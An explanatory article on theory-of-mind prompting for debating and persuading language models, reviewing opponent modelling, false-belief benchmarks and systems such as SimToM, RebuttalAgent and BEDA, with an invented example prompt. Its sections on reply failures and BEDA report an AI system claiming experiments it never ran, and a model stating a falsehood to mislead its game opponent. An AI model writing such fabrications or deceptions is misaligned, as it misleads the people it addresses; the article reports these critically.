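# Theory-of-mind prompting for debating language models: how to model an opponent's reasoning and test whether it helps

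## What it means for a debating model to model its opponent

Researchers have large language models debate people and one another, sometimes to change a listener's mind and sometimes to help a judge settle a question. Theory-of-mind prompting instructs a debating model to state, before it writes its own argument, what the other party believes, which objections that party will raise and how firmly it holds them. The name comes from psychology, where theory of mind means the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain, predict or influence what they do.

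Suppose two models debate whether to close a city centre to cars. The one in favour argues that the air will be cleaner. Its opponent objects that bus fares are too high and that shops will lose the customers who drive in. In the next round, the opponent repeats only the objection about shops. A debater that ignores this repeats its argument about clean air at greater length. A better one replies that most of the shops' customers already come on foot or by bus, and that quieter streets would bring more of them. That reply rests on the inference that the opponent holds the objection about shops far more firmly than the one about fares.

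Researchers use the term "opponent model" for a debater's estimate of the other party's beliefs, aims and likely next arguments. The term refers to this estimate, not to the language model doing the debating. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026) counts something similar among the preconditions of reasoning in groups. An arguer must understand that a peer holds a different belief and that evidence can change it, and so must distinguish "it is raining" from "she believes it is raining".

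Developers can get a language model to model its opponent in several ways. Prompting gives the model written instructions and leaves the model itself unchanged. Chain-of-thought prompting asks it to write out intermediate steps before its answer, and a theory-of-mind prompt is a special case in which those steps concern another party's mind. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal numerical settings by training it further on examples of the desired output. Reinforcement learning also changes these settings. The model produces arguments, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely.

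### The false-belief task and what passing it shows

Psychologists test for theory of mind with a short story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she returns. The right answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) points out that reaching it requires considering both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is, which Anne has made false. A child who says "the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of where Sally thinks it is. Children pass at about age four, according to Leslie (1994), who credits the term "theory of mind" to a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff. In the 1985 experiment that gave the task its name, 23 of 27 typically developing children answered correctly, compared with 4 of 20 autistic children.

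Language models have passed tests based on stories of this kind since about 2023, but passing doesn't show that a model understands how a belief and a desire together cause Sally's search. It could answer "the basket" using only the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and also criticizes the task for having the child or model watch Sally without ever interacting with her. People mostly use theory of mind in exchanges they take part in, both to predict and to plan what to say.

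A spectator only has to predict where Sally will look, but a participant who wants her to open the box must find out what she believes and then tell her something that will get her to open it. Debating also requires this second skill, which Moore and colleagues call planning theory of mind. It involves finding out what another party believes and wants, then choosing an intervention that will change what it does.

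Language models can know what someone believes without using that knowledge. In SimpleToM, a 2024 benchmark by Yuling Gu and colleagues, leading models were almost always right about what a character in a story knew, but OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly predicted what the character would do next only 49.5% of the time. Reminders about the character's mental state, together with chain-of-thought prompting, raised that to 93.5%. Moore and colleagues found a related gap in a persuasion game, where OpenAI's o1-preview beat people when it was told the target's beliefs but did worse than people when it had to discover those beliefs itself. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, answering a question about someone's beliefs correctly doesn't show that a model will use that answer when it picks an argument. The SimpleToM result also gives some reason to expect theory-of-mind prompts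 to help, since GPT-4o evidently had the relevant knowledge and needed an instruction to use it.

### Orders of theory of mind

An opponent may be forming a picture of the debater at the same time. Researchers count the depth of such reasoning in orders. A party at order 0 ignores other minds, a party at order 1 predicts an order-0 party, and a party at order 2 predicts an order-1 party. In the dispute about cars the difference might sound like this:

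| Order | What the debater considers | A sentence from the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The topic alone | "Closing the centre will make the air cleaner." |
| 1 | What the opponent believes | "You expect the shops to lose trade, so look at how their customers travel." |
| 2 | What the opponent believes about the debater's own beliefs | "You think I care only about the air and have no answer on the shops, so I will begin with the shops." |

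Test questions for the higher orders nest one belief inside another: where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is? That looks like fourth-order reasoning. But if all four people watched someone move the cake, and each knows that the others watched, a single event settles the whole question and nobody needs to keep four perspectives apart. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, therefore propose to count events instead of words. For a question with *k* nested believers, they take each successive part of the chain (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on) and find the latest event that settles it. If *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are those events, the effective order is the number of different ones among them:

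*r* = |{*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*

In the cake story, *r* is 1. When You and colleagues audited Hi-ToM, an established benchmark, only 2.5% of its 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of four, and the average was 2.07. Such shortcuts may explain much of the success that models were earlier reported to have with deeply nested beliefs.

You and colleagues then wrote questions in which every layer depends on a separate event. Four recent models, asked for a direct answer, averaged 73.5% on first-order questions, 44.6% on second-order and 20.0% on fourth-order. The best of them, GPT-6 Sol, scored 92.0%, 62.0% and 32.5%. People answered only about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly, but unlike the models, they could not reread the stories.

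The stories are about where objects are, not about disputed questions like traffic, so the figures apply only loosely to debate. They do suggest that a model would handle a prompt asking "what does your opponent believe?" much more reliably than one asking "what does your opponent think you believe?". Deeper reasoning can also hurt a debater that overestimates how deeply its opponent reasons.

### Opponent, persuadee, judge and fellow agent

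Studies in this field use "opponent" for parties in different roles. Strictly, the opponent is the one who argues back. The persuadee is the party whose opinion the speaker tries to change. A judge hears both debaters and decides between them, and a fellow agent works with the speaker on a joint task.

When a debater argues with one doubtful person, the opponent is also the person to be persuaded. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, give the example of a health adviser who wants a student to join a programme for giving up smoking. The student is reluctant and will not say why. The student may expect to become anxious, eat less and grow too thin, or may expect to eat more and put on weight. If the adviser guesses that the worry is anxiety and weight loss, the adviser can mention the programme's free yoga classes, but a wrong guess means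 answering a fear the student does not have. Besides the student's beliefs, the adviser needs to know the student's concerns, meaning the things that matter to the student. Hadoux and colleagues also describe a hospital fundraiser who stops someone who looks like a professor and talks about cancer research instead of hearing equipment. The passer-by finds both claims about the hospital equally credible, but the one about cancer research addresses a concern.

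An agent can use a similar model of a fellow agent to reach agreement rather than to win. Black and Atkinson designed a dialogue system in which agents deciding together how to act choose their arguments based on a model of what is important to the recipient. The agents can agree on an action that each finds acceptable even if their preferences still differ.

The labels "opponent" and "persuadee" are easily confused. *ARGUS* (2026), a system that writes persuasive text, builds an "opponent model" that lists the positions its audience holds, the belief or motivation behind each, and the emotional themes likely to move them. These readers hold objections, as opponents do, but they are also the people the text has to persuade.

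In a refereed debate, a debater predicts its opponent but has to convince the judge, so treating the two as one does damage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each debater one of two opposing statements and instructs it to persuade the judge over three rounds without conceding. No argument can win the opponent over, however well it fits the opponent's beliefs, and the opponent may not even believe the statement it defends. A debater can usefully predict only the opponent's next attack, which matters only to the extent that it might sway the judge.

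In the city-centre example, adding a judge changes which argument the debater should make. The opponent's firmest objection is still the loss of trade, but the judge is worried about whether ambulances can get through. A debater that models only its opponent, however accurately, will lose because it spends its speech on shops.

*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models the opponent and the audience separately. One part of its system rehearses the attacks the other side may make, while another simulates an audience whose feedback guides the revision of each speech. This suits the contest it studies, where the winner is the side that shifts more of the audience's votes towards itself.

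A description of the judge can strongly influence which side a debater chooses. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four language models moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, described a judge whose character ran against the model's own view, and asked each model which side it would defend. The models often switched to the side that would suit the judge, but rarely switched when the researchers left the description out. The actual judge was a weaker language model without the described character, which the researchers had told to stay objective. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own prior view, so switching may have lost them verdicts, though the study did not measure this.

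The verdicts depended heavily on the question. In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time on average, across different pairs of debaters. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign of the judge's prior beliefs, though some questions may have had a side that was easier to argue. Either way, the opponent's identity had little effect on the verdict.

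To determine what a language model believed, Carro and colleagues asked it each question five times, took the most frequent answer as its stance, and checked whether that stance stayed the same when the question was reworded. They kept 145 of 300 questions, because at least one of the four models answered each of the others inconsistently. A debater that attributes a firm belief to another language model may therefore be describing an answer that would change with different phrasing.

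### From argument graphs to prompts

Opponent models are older than language models. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung represented a dispute as a graph whose points are arguments and whose arrows are attacks, and defined which sets of arguments can be accepted together and answer every attack on them. This method identifies the arguments that survive, but not which one a speaker should use on a particular listener, so researchers on argumentation turned to opponent models. *Arguing Using Opponent Models* (Oren and Norman, 2010) is an early example. In this tradition, a full opponent model covers the other party's beliefs, abilities, preferences, objectives and strategy.

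Rienstra, Thimm and Oren (2013), in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation*, made the opponent model recursive, so that an agent could reason about what its opponent knew of the agent's own knowledge. They added probabilities for cases where the agent was unsure which opponent model was right. They also added "virtual arguments", which the agent does not know but presumes the opponent might have, as a simple way to allow for risk. In their tests, the added expressiveness improved an agent's performance in dialogue.

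Hadoux and colleagues tested a model of beliefs and concerns on people rather than software agents, in conversations about university tuition fees. Their tailored system spoke with 126 participants, and a baseline system that picked its counterarguments at random spoke with 119. On a scale from −3 to 3, opinions moved by an average of 0.162 points with the tailored system and 0.139 with the random one. Only the tailored system's effect was statistically significant, but the averages are so close that this is weak evidence that tailoring helped. Countering every argument a participant raised also did not seem to be enough to persuade them. In the conversations where the system did so, which would count as victories under Dung's theory, the random system produced the larger average movement, 0.203 points against 0.165.

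In another line of research, machines learned to model others by observation. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict the behaviour of artificial agents moving about small grid worlds. One part of the network summarised an agent's character from its past episodes, a second summarised its current state of mind, and a third combined the two summaries into a prediction. The researchers built a version of the Sally-Anne task in which an agent saw an object it wanted, walked away to reach a subgoal, and sometimes missed the moment when the objects swapped places. Although the network's input included every swap, it predicted that an agent too far away to notice would go back to the old spot. It did so even when its training had included no swaps, though its predictions then reflected the limit of the agent's sight less sharply than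 they should have. Rabinowitz and colleagues placed this work in the history of opponent modelling, but their network only predicted agents and never had to influence one.

Older systems represented their opponent as a graph or a string of numbers, but a prompted language model can describe its opponent in a few sentences of prose. *RebuttalAgent* (2026), a system that drafts replies to academic reviewers, traces the development of opponent modelling since those older systems. SimToM (2023) uses one prompt to narrow a story down to what one character knows and a second to have the model answer from that character's position. ToMAP (2025) combines opponent modelling with reinforcement learning to produce more persuasive arguments. A prompted debater's description of its opponent depends a great deal on how the prompt asks for it.

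## Writing a prompt that asks for the opponent's view

A theory-of-mind prompt for debate has the model open a private field for notes, list the counterclaims its opponent is likely to hold, estimate how firmly the opponent holds each one, choose a strategy, and only then write the public reply. A counterclaim is any claim the opponent could hold or raise against the model's position. Researchers disagree about whether one prompt should cover all five steps or each step needs a separate call to the model.

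### An invented example

Two models debated the motion "This city should close its centre to private cars". The opponent began by saying that shops in the centre barely cover their costs and will close if they lose the customers who drive in. It mentioned a neighbour who uses a wheelchair and cannot reach the clinic by bus, and added, "I suppose the traffic might just move to nearby streets." The debater in favour answered with a speech about clean air. The opponent replied, "Clean air doesn't pay a shopkeeper's rent. If those shops close, nothing else you gain is worth it. And how does my neighbour get to the clinic?"

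The debater now has to write its next speech, and the developer sends it the transcript with this prompt:

> You are arguing for the motion "This city should close its centre to private cars". Read the whole transcript. Then write two parts, headed PRIVATE NOTES and PUBLIC REPLY. Your opponent will see only the public reply.
>
> In the private notes:
>
> 1. List up to five counterclaims that this opponent holds or is likely to raise. Word each one so that the opponent would accept it as its own view.
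> 2. Beside each, copy the words from the transcript that support your estimate. If there are none, write "guess".
> 3. Rate how firmly the opponent holds each one, where 0 = does not hold it, 1 = mentioned it in passing, 2 = asserted it once, 3 = repeated it or gave a concrete example, and 4 = treats it as reason enough to reject the motion. Never rate a guess above 1.
> 4. Choose a strategy for each: answer with evidence, concede and amend the proposal, ask a question, or ignore it. Decide which counterclaim to address first.
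>
> In the public reply:
>
> 5. Write at most 100 words to the opponent, following your strategy. Use only facts from the transcript and the list below. Do not mention the notes or the ratings.
>
> Facts: In a city survey, 7 in 10 shoppers came to the centre on foot, by bicycle or by bus. The draft plan lets cars carrying disabled residents enter at any time.

The debater fills in its private notes as follows:

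| Counterclaim | Words in the transcript | Firmness (0–4) | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops will lose trade. | "If those shops close, nothing else you gain is worth it." | 4 | Take first. Answer with the survey, concede that the drivers matter, offer a trial. |
| Disabled residents will lose access. | "How does my neighbour get to the clinic?" | 3 | Answer the question directly with the exemption. |
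| Traffic will move to nearby streets. | "I suppose the traffic might just move" | 1 | Leave alone unless the opponent returns to it. |

Without the notes, a debater with the same two facts might write:

> Closing the centre to private cars will give everyone cleaner air and quieter streets. Children and older people suffer most from the fumes. Many people will stop driving in altogether, which should ease some people's worries about traffic on nearby streets. Shops will benefit, since 7 in 10 shoppers already come on foot, by bicycle or by bus. Disabled residents can still drive in.

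With them, it writes:

> You're right that clean air is no use to a trader who has gone out of business. But 7 in 10 shoppers already come on foot, by bicycle or by bus, and they lose nothing under the plan. The other three matter too, so let's try it for a year and look at the shops' takings before we decide. Your neighbour can still go to the clinic by car, because the plan lets cars carrying disabled residents in at any time.

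Both replies contain the same two facts. The second is mostly about the objection that could decide the matter for this opponent, and it doesn't bring back a worry about traffic that the opponent had mostly dropped. The exchange is invented, so it can't show that such a reply persuades anyone.

### What each part is for and how it fails

The private notes field lets the debater admit that an objection is strong, which it has a reason not to do if the opponent sees everything it writes. Many recent models already reason in hidden text before they answer, but a notes field puts the debater's estimate of the opponent's view in a fixed place where a developer can read it. When this fails, it is usually because the developer's program forwards the notes with the reply, the reply gives them away ("I can tell that shops are what you really care about"), or the program discards the notes after each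 round and the debater has to start again.

The list of counterclaims stops the debater from answering only the easiest objection. ToMAP, the trained persuader, also starts from a prompted list. Such a list can go out of date, or it can contain objections that anybody might raise on the topic, whether or not this opponent holds them. Wang and colleagues' debating system addresses both problems. It prepares likely attacks before the debate, then keeps a separate record of the claims actually made. After each speech, it adds new claims, marks those that have been attacked, and judges each claim's importance by counting visits to it. A prompt can imitate this by giving the debater its old list and asking it to make corrections.

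The debater can use the firmness rating to decide which points to focus on, and the developer can check the rating against the quotation beside it. Models tend to err by treating a doubt as a conviction. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which Mary urges John to study online privacy before a job interview. John answers that he is "not sure how relevant online privacy is to the project". Human annotators recorded that he was uncertain about the benefit. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote that John believed such study was unnecessary, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that he thought online privacy irrelevant. A debater with those notes would try to refute a position John had not taken, when he might only have needed an explanation.

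It can also be unclear whether a single number measures the opponent's certainty or the debater's certainty about the opponent. *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026), the paper that introduced RebuttalAgent, makes a similar distinction. Its prompt tells the model to judge how serious each of a reviewer's criticisms is and, separately, to state how confident it is in its own classification. The prompt above makes the distinction more crudely, with the word "guess".

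Choosing a strategy turns a description of the opponent into a decision about what to write. In one example from *ARGUS*, the system had to argue that autonomous cars have safety algorithms. Its audience model predicted that readers would regard "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase, so its plan defined the term before giving evidence, since evidence about a phrase readers consider empty would not have helped. Removing the planning stage and passing the audience model straight to the writing stage lowered win rates more than removing the audience model did. A strategy such as "address the concern respectfully" fails in much the same way as having no strategy, because it doesn't specify what the reply should say or in what order.

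The public reply can fail because the model doesn't use its own notes, much as GPT-4o failed to apply what it had correctly inferred about the characters in SimpleToM. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found a wider gap in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model correctly identified what a character knew in 99.4% of cases but correctly predicted the character's behaviour in only 28.9%. A reminder in the prompt raised the second figure to 63.2%, which still left more than a third of the predictions wrong. A developer who splits the work into several calls should therefore paste the notes into the last call and tell the model to follow them.

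The reply can also follow the notes too closely. In a sample that He and colleagues present as a success, a reviewer asks how a certain mathematical space was chosen and whether the choice affects performance. RebuttalAgent infers that the reviewer wants experimental evidence. It writes that "we have conducted additional experiments", reports results, and refers the reviewer to "Section X.Y". But RebuttalAgent only writes text and cannot run experiments. This happened even though He and colleagues had removed comments that call for new experiments from its training data to keep it from making up results. A debating model that has inferred what would satisfy its opponent may supply it even if it is false, which is why the example prompt restricts the reply to listed facts.

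### Perspective-taking in two calls

SimToM, an early and influential design, uses a separate model call to work out the other party's view. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) took the idea from simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by first imagining themselves in the other's position and then reasoning from there. In one of the paper's stories, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, a man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking, and she then adds cinnamon. When asked what kind of latte she believes the customer got, a model given the whole story often answers "oat milk", which is correct about the drink but isn't what she believes.

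SimToM's first call asks which events the woman knows about, and the second contains only those events and the question, so the swap can no longer mislead the model. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on false-belief questions shows the effect, here on two collections of such stories:

| Method | ToMI | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 67.25% | 41.0% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 34.0% | 56.25% |
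| SimToM, two calls | 81.0% | 70.5% |
| SimToM's two steps in one call | 58.75% | 50.75% |
| General reasoning first, answer in a second call | 31.75% | 37.25% |
| Second call with perspectives written by people | 96% | 96% |

Putting both steps into one call lost most or all of the benefit. Using two calls didn't help by itself either. When the first call asked only for general reasoning, the model did worse than when it was asked the question directly. The gain came from removing the hidden event from the model's input before it answered. Most of the remaining errors probably came from poor filtering, since the same model did very well when people did the filtering (last row).

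Results on later models are less encouraging. *UniToMBench* (2025) reports fairly consistent improvements for OpenAI's models but declines for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B on some tasks, especially stories that change over time. With SimToM, models sometimes answered as if all the characters shared the same knowledge, which is the error SimToM was meant to prevent. Saxena and colleagues compared several prompting methods on three models and four benchmarks. SimToM did best in only one of the twelve model-benchmark pairings, while a plain reminder of the character's mental state did best for all three models on SimpleToM.

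*Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (2025) points out that SimToM's filter applies only where something in the story's world changes. Its own, simpler method makes the model start its answer with "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", using whichever name the question mentions. SimToM's filter also has almost nothing to remove in a public debate, because both sides have read every speech. The debater must instead infer the opponent's reasons, and it may invent them. When Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about everyday situations, the model sometimes filled a gap sensibly, guessing from a passing mention of studying that someone had been too busy to return a message. At other times it invented a premise and built a detailed perspective on it.

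A separate call still makes sense when the debater has information the opponent lacks, such as unpublished figures or its own notes. If the call contains only the shared transcript, the model cannot attribute that information to the opponent.

### Profile, strategy and response

RebuttalAgent works on a written dispute with a person who has already stated their objections. Given a peer review and one comment from it, the system first writes a profile of the reviewer. Part of the profile covers the whole review:

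- the recommendation the reviewer is likely to make
- the reviewer's attitude, for example constructive or dismissive
- the reviewer's main area of concern
- how well the reviewer seems to know the subject

The rest covers the single comment, classifying the complaint as one about significance, method, experiments or presentation, then more narrowly (as a missing comparison, say, or an unjustified assumption), and rating it as major or minor. The system then writes a numbered strategy, followed by a response that draws on the relevant paragraphs of the paper. The same criticism can therefore lead to a technical defence for a sceptical expert or an explanation of a term for a generalist.

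He and colleagues trained the system as well as prompting it. They collected about 70,000 comments from real reviews and had several stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, write a profile, a strategy and a response for each comment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on these examples. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which the fine-tuned model scored its own candidate answers on the quality of the analysis and the reply, with lower scores for stock phrases.

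A separate scoring model, which they trained to agree with human ratings, then marked replies from 0 to 10. RebuttalAgent's average was 18.3% higher than that of the untrained Qwen3-8B:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 7.96 |
| RebuttalAgent | 9.42 |
| RebuttalAgent without the reviewer profile | 9.04 |
| RebuttalAgent without the strategy | 9.31 |
| RebuttalAgent without what the paper labels "thinking" | 9.37 |
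| GPT-4.1 | 8.50 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted to plan a strategy first | 8.37 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted for profile, strategy and response | 8.76 |
| o3 | 9.21 |
| o3, prompted for profile, strategy and response | 9.34 |

Modelling the reviewer accounts for only about a quarter of the 18.3% gain. The full gain is 1.46 points, and removing the reviewer's profile lowers it by 0.38. Most of the gain evidently came from training on good replies. For someone who can write prompts but cannot train a model, the relevant results are those for GPT-4.1 and o3. The three-stage prompt raised their scores by 0.26 and 0.13 points, while a looser instruction to plan a strategy first made GPT-4.1 slightly worse.

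He and colleagues also gave RebuttalAgent's notes to other models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.96 without them, 7.10 with the reviewer profile alone, 7.80 with the strategy alone and 7.76 with both. As in *ARGUS*, a description of the other party helped little until it was turned into a plan.

The ranking of systems depends on the scorer. With GPT-5 as the scorer, o3 came first at 8.64 and RebuttalAgent fell to 7.83, still far ahead of the untrained Qwen3-8B at 6.02. Three experienced reviewers, who rated replies to 100 comments without knowing where each reply came from, put RebuttalAgent first, at 9.57 against 9.26 for o3. All of these scores rate how good a reply looks, not whether it changed the mind of the reviewer who wrote the comment.

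### Help from earlier conversations

An estimate of someone's beliefs after two or three remarks will be uncertain, so a person would think of similar people they had argued with before. Ma and colleagues built a system that does something like this. They stored 1,564 moments from 404 persuasive conversations, each with a summary and labels for the persuadee's attitude, the persuadee's beliefs and the persuader's next move. For a new conversation, the system retrieves the most similar moments and uses them in three steps.

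The first step estimates what Ma and colleagues call desire, the persuadee's willingness to go along with the proposal: −1 for unwilling, 0 for hesitant and 1 for willing. The system combines the language model's own probabilities with the proportions found among the retrieved moments and picks the value with the highest total:

*d*\* = argmax over *d* of [ *α* · *P*_model(*d*) + (1 − *α*) · *P*_past(*d*) ]

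In the main experiments *α* was 0.5, which gives both sources equal weight. In John's case, four of the five retrieved moments involved an unwilling persuadee. Suppose the fifth involved a hesitant one, and the model alone had given hesitation a probability of 0.6 and unwillingness 0.3. The combined score would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 for unwillingness and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 for hesitation, so the retrieved moments would change the prediction from hesitation to unwillingness.

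The second step puts the retrieved conversations into the prompt as examples and asks the model to describe the persuadee's beliefs in a line of text. The third step chooses one of nine strategies, such as giving an example, reflecting the other person's feelings or asking what worries them. It combines probabilities the same way as the first step but gives the past cases more weight (0.7 against 0.3).

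On 100 further conversations, the accuracies were:

| System | Desire | Belief | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5, chain-of-thought prompt | 70.9% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, chain-of-thought prompt | 50.9% | 39.4% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieved conversations | 72.8% | 54.6% | 39.8% |

Telling either model to think step by step barely helped, whereas the retrieved cases improved every score. The comparison with GPT-5 is somewhat suspect, however. The small model beat GPT-5 on beliefs by a wide margin even before it had retrieved anything, which is hard to explain if the score measures insight into people. The annotators also wrote beliefs in a set style ("uncertain about the benefit of..."), which a model can copy if it has just seen examples. GPT-5 saw none, because the retrieval method needs access to a model's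 internal probabilities. Strategy accuracy measures agreement with what the original persuader did next, which was not necessarily the best choice.

A test with people gives better evidence. Six volunteers each set five topics and talked to three systems, and five graduate students in linguistics compared the results. They judged Qwen3-8B with retrieval more persuasive than plain GPT-5 in 42.8% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26.3%. They judged it better at recognising the volunteer's state of mind in 55.2% and worse in 26.5%. Its lead in persuasion was smaller over GPT-5 with a chain-of-thought prompt, at 42.5% to 36.3%.

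The method also has drawbacks. Retrieved conversations sometimes introduced material unrelated to the current one, and the three steps together took about eight seconds per turn. The most useful part for debaters may be a rule in the annotators' instructions to keep a persuadee's objection on record until somebody addressed it, even if the persuadee had stopped mentioning it. Without this rule, a debater might assume that an opponent who dropped an objection out of politeness had agreed.

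### One call or several

All these designs divide the work into stages, but *LLM Debate Opponent* (2025) gives reason to doubt that this helps. Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues wanted a practice opponent for debate students, so they asked experienced debaters how they construct a counterargument. The experts list the premises an argument depends on, choose which one to attack, and then write. For example, the argument "homework should be abolished because it infringes on free time" depends on the unstated premise that free time is more productive, and attacking that premise weakens the argument more than disputing how long homework takes.

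Ozaki and colleagues turned this into three designs. In the fullest, the model listed stated and unstated premises and chose among them using the experts' criteria for a critical premise. The second design considered only stated premises, and the third also dropped the criteria. The researchers tested each design both with a separate call for each stage and with all the instructions in a single prompt. Adding a plain request for a counterargument brought the total to seven methods. Three language models wrote counterarguments on 100 debate topics, and GPT-4o compared the results.

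In direct comparisons of overall strength, the single prompt won 65.4% of the time with the fullest design, 56.1% with the second, and 49.5%, or about even, with the third. It also won 61% to 68% of comparisons, depending on the design, on whether the counterargument attacked a critical premise. The plain request did surprisingly well, ranking slightly above the best multi-call method. Only the fullest design in a single prompt clearly beat it.

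Ozaki and colleagues give three explanations. First, a model that reads the motion and writes the counterargument in one call can use what it has learned about which replies go with which claims, while a chain of narrow subtasks drifts from the motion's main issue. Second, if the model invents a premise in an early call, it treats that premise as fact in later ones. Third, choosing which premise to attack is difficult. In earlier work by the same group, experts accepted only 79% of the premises that GPT-4 picked as good targets, and the experts did not always agree with each other. A separate selection call makes everything that follows depend on that one uncertain choice.

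The evidence has weaknesses. Human experts agreed only modestly when they ranked the counterarguments (0.30 to 0.36 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), and the models date from 2024. The test also gave the models a single short argument with no earlier speeches, so they had no particular opponent whose beliefs they could infer.

*ARGUS* gives contrary evidence from newer models. Its pipeline beat a plain request on all three datasets with all three models, and human readers who ranked arguments on 30 propositions also preferred it. But unlike the plain request, the pipeline searched the web for evidence and revised its drafts repeatedly. Removing the revision stage hurt its performance more than removing the audience model or the plan. These results show that a long pipeline can produce strong arguments, but not that dividing the reasoning about the audience into separate calls made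 them strong.

Wilf and colleagues found that merging two calls into one made the result much worse, while Ozaki and colleagues found that merging usually improved it. The findings are compatible because the tasks differ in what the model should see in the final call. A model asked what the woman with the latte believes must not see the swap, and a separate call guarantees that it doesn't. But the model must see the whole argument to write a good counterargument, and separate calls tend to replace the argument with a summary that may be wrong.

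A debater's reply is mostly a task of the second kind, so the better default is the form used in the car example, where the model sees the full transcript and writes the notes and the reply in one response. If the debater has information that its opponent lacks, the developer can estimate the opponent's beliefs in a separate call that sees only the shared transcript. The reply call should still receive that transcript along with the notes, so that the model has a chance to notice when the notes are wrong.

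## Choosing the next argument from a picture of the opponent

A debater that knows its opponent cares most about the shops may still have several arguments about them to choose from. The prompt for the car-free centre only told the debater to choose a strategy and left the model to decide how. Researchers have tried two more explicit rules. One is to filter the available facts by what the listener already knows, and the other is to predict the likely replies to each argument.

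### Filtering facts by what the listener knows

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, define two things a speaker can do with a fact. In an adversarial act, the speaker tells the listener something the listener does not know. In an alignment act, the speaker mentions something they both know. A speaker can rarely be certain what someone else knows, so the definitions use probabilities. Speaker *A* may use a fact *E* only if *A* is nearly sure that it is true:

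*P*_A(*E*) ≥ 1 − *ε*

The speaker must also be nearly sure about the listener, *B*:

- adversarial act: *P*_A(*B* does not know *E*) ≥ 1 − *ε*
- alignment act: *P*_A(*B* knows *E*) ≥ 1 − *ε*

The number *ε* is the amount of doubt the speaker will tolerate. If *ε* is 0.1, the speaker must be at least 90% sure on both counts. Suppose the debater who wants to close the city centre to cars makes these estimates:

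| Fact | Probability that it is true | Probability that the opponent knows it | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 shoppers come on foot, by bicycle or by bus. | 0.95 | 0.05 | Adversarial act |
| Many shops in the centre barely cover their costs. | 0.95 | 0.99 | Alignment act |
| Cars carrying disabled residents may enter at any time. | 0.99 | 0.15 | None |

The survey qualifies as new to the opponent, and the shops' thin margins qualify as common ground because the opponent brought them up. The exemption for disabled residents does not qualify as new, because the debater is only 85% sure that the opponent hasn't heard of it. The opponent asked how a neighbour would get to the clinic, which suggests that it hasn't, but the question may have been rhetorical. The exemption would qualify if *ε* were 0.2. Li and colleagues keep *ε* the same for every model but do not give its value.

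In this example, the filter discards the one fact that answers the opponent's direct question, because it depends only on what the opponent knows and not on what the opponent wants to know. An obscure fact about bus timetables could easily pass. BEDA treats all the facts that pass as equally good, so a debater would still need something like the firmness ratings to choose among them. The label "adversarial" is harsher than the definition, which covers any speaker who truthfully tells an opponent something new.

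BEDA starts with a fixed list of facts. It trains a classifier built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, to estimate from the conversation which facts are true and which the listener knows. It then passes suitable facts to a large language model, which writes the next remark and needs no extra training.

The adversarial test is a game between a homeowner and a burglar. A valuable object is in one of two containers, and the homeowner wins if the burglar opens the other one. Each player may know extra facts, for example that a noise came from one container or that a friend opened it three hours ago. Li and colleagues compared BEDA with a version that received random beliefs about the burglar. The percentages below are games the homeowner won:

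| Method | GPT-4.1-nano | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| No beliefs supplied | 52.7% | 56.9% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 58.7% | 52.8% |
| Random beliefs | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| BEDA | 73.3% | 68.3% |

GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, gained 20.6 points with BEDA. Random beliefs alone gave it 6.6 of those points, perhaps because any short list of facts gives a weak model something specific to talk about. The other 14 depended on better beliefs about the burglar. Without the random version, it would have been easy to credit the opponent model with the whole gain.

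This game rewards misleading the listener and is not a debate, so the results are weak evidence of whether BEDA would produce good arguments. The truth requirement covers only the facts the language model receives, so the model can still write false statements. In one game, a homeowner was told that a painting was in a plastic pouch but assured the burglar that it was in an enamelled container. A debater built this way would need a separate check that its speeches are true.

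James lost that game. The classifier had labeled the burglar as unaware that he had opened the pouch four hours earlier and seen the painting inside. James kept insisting on the other container, and the burglar went straight to the pouch.

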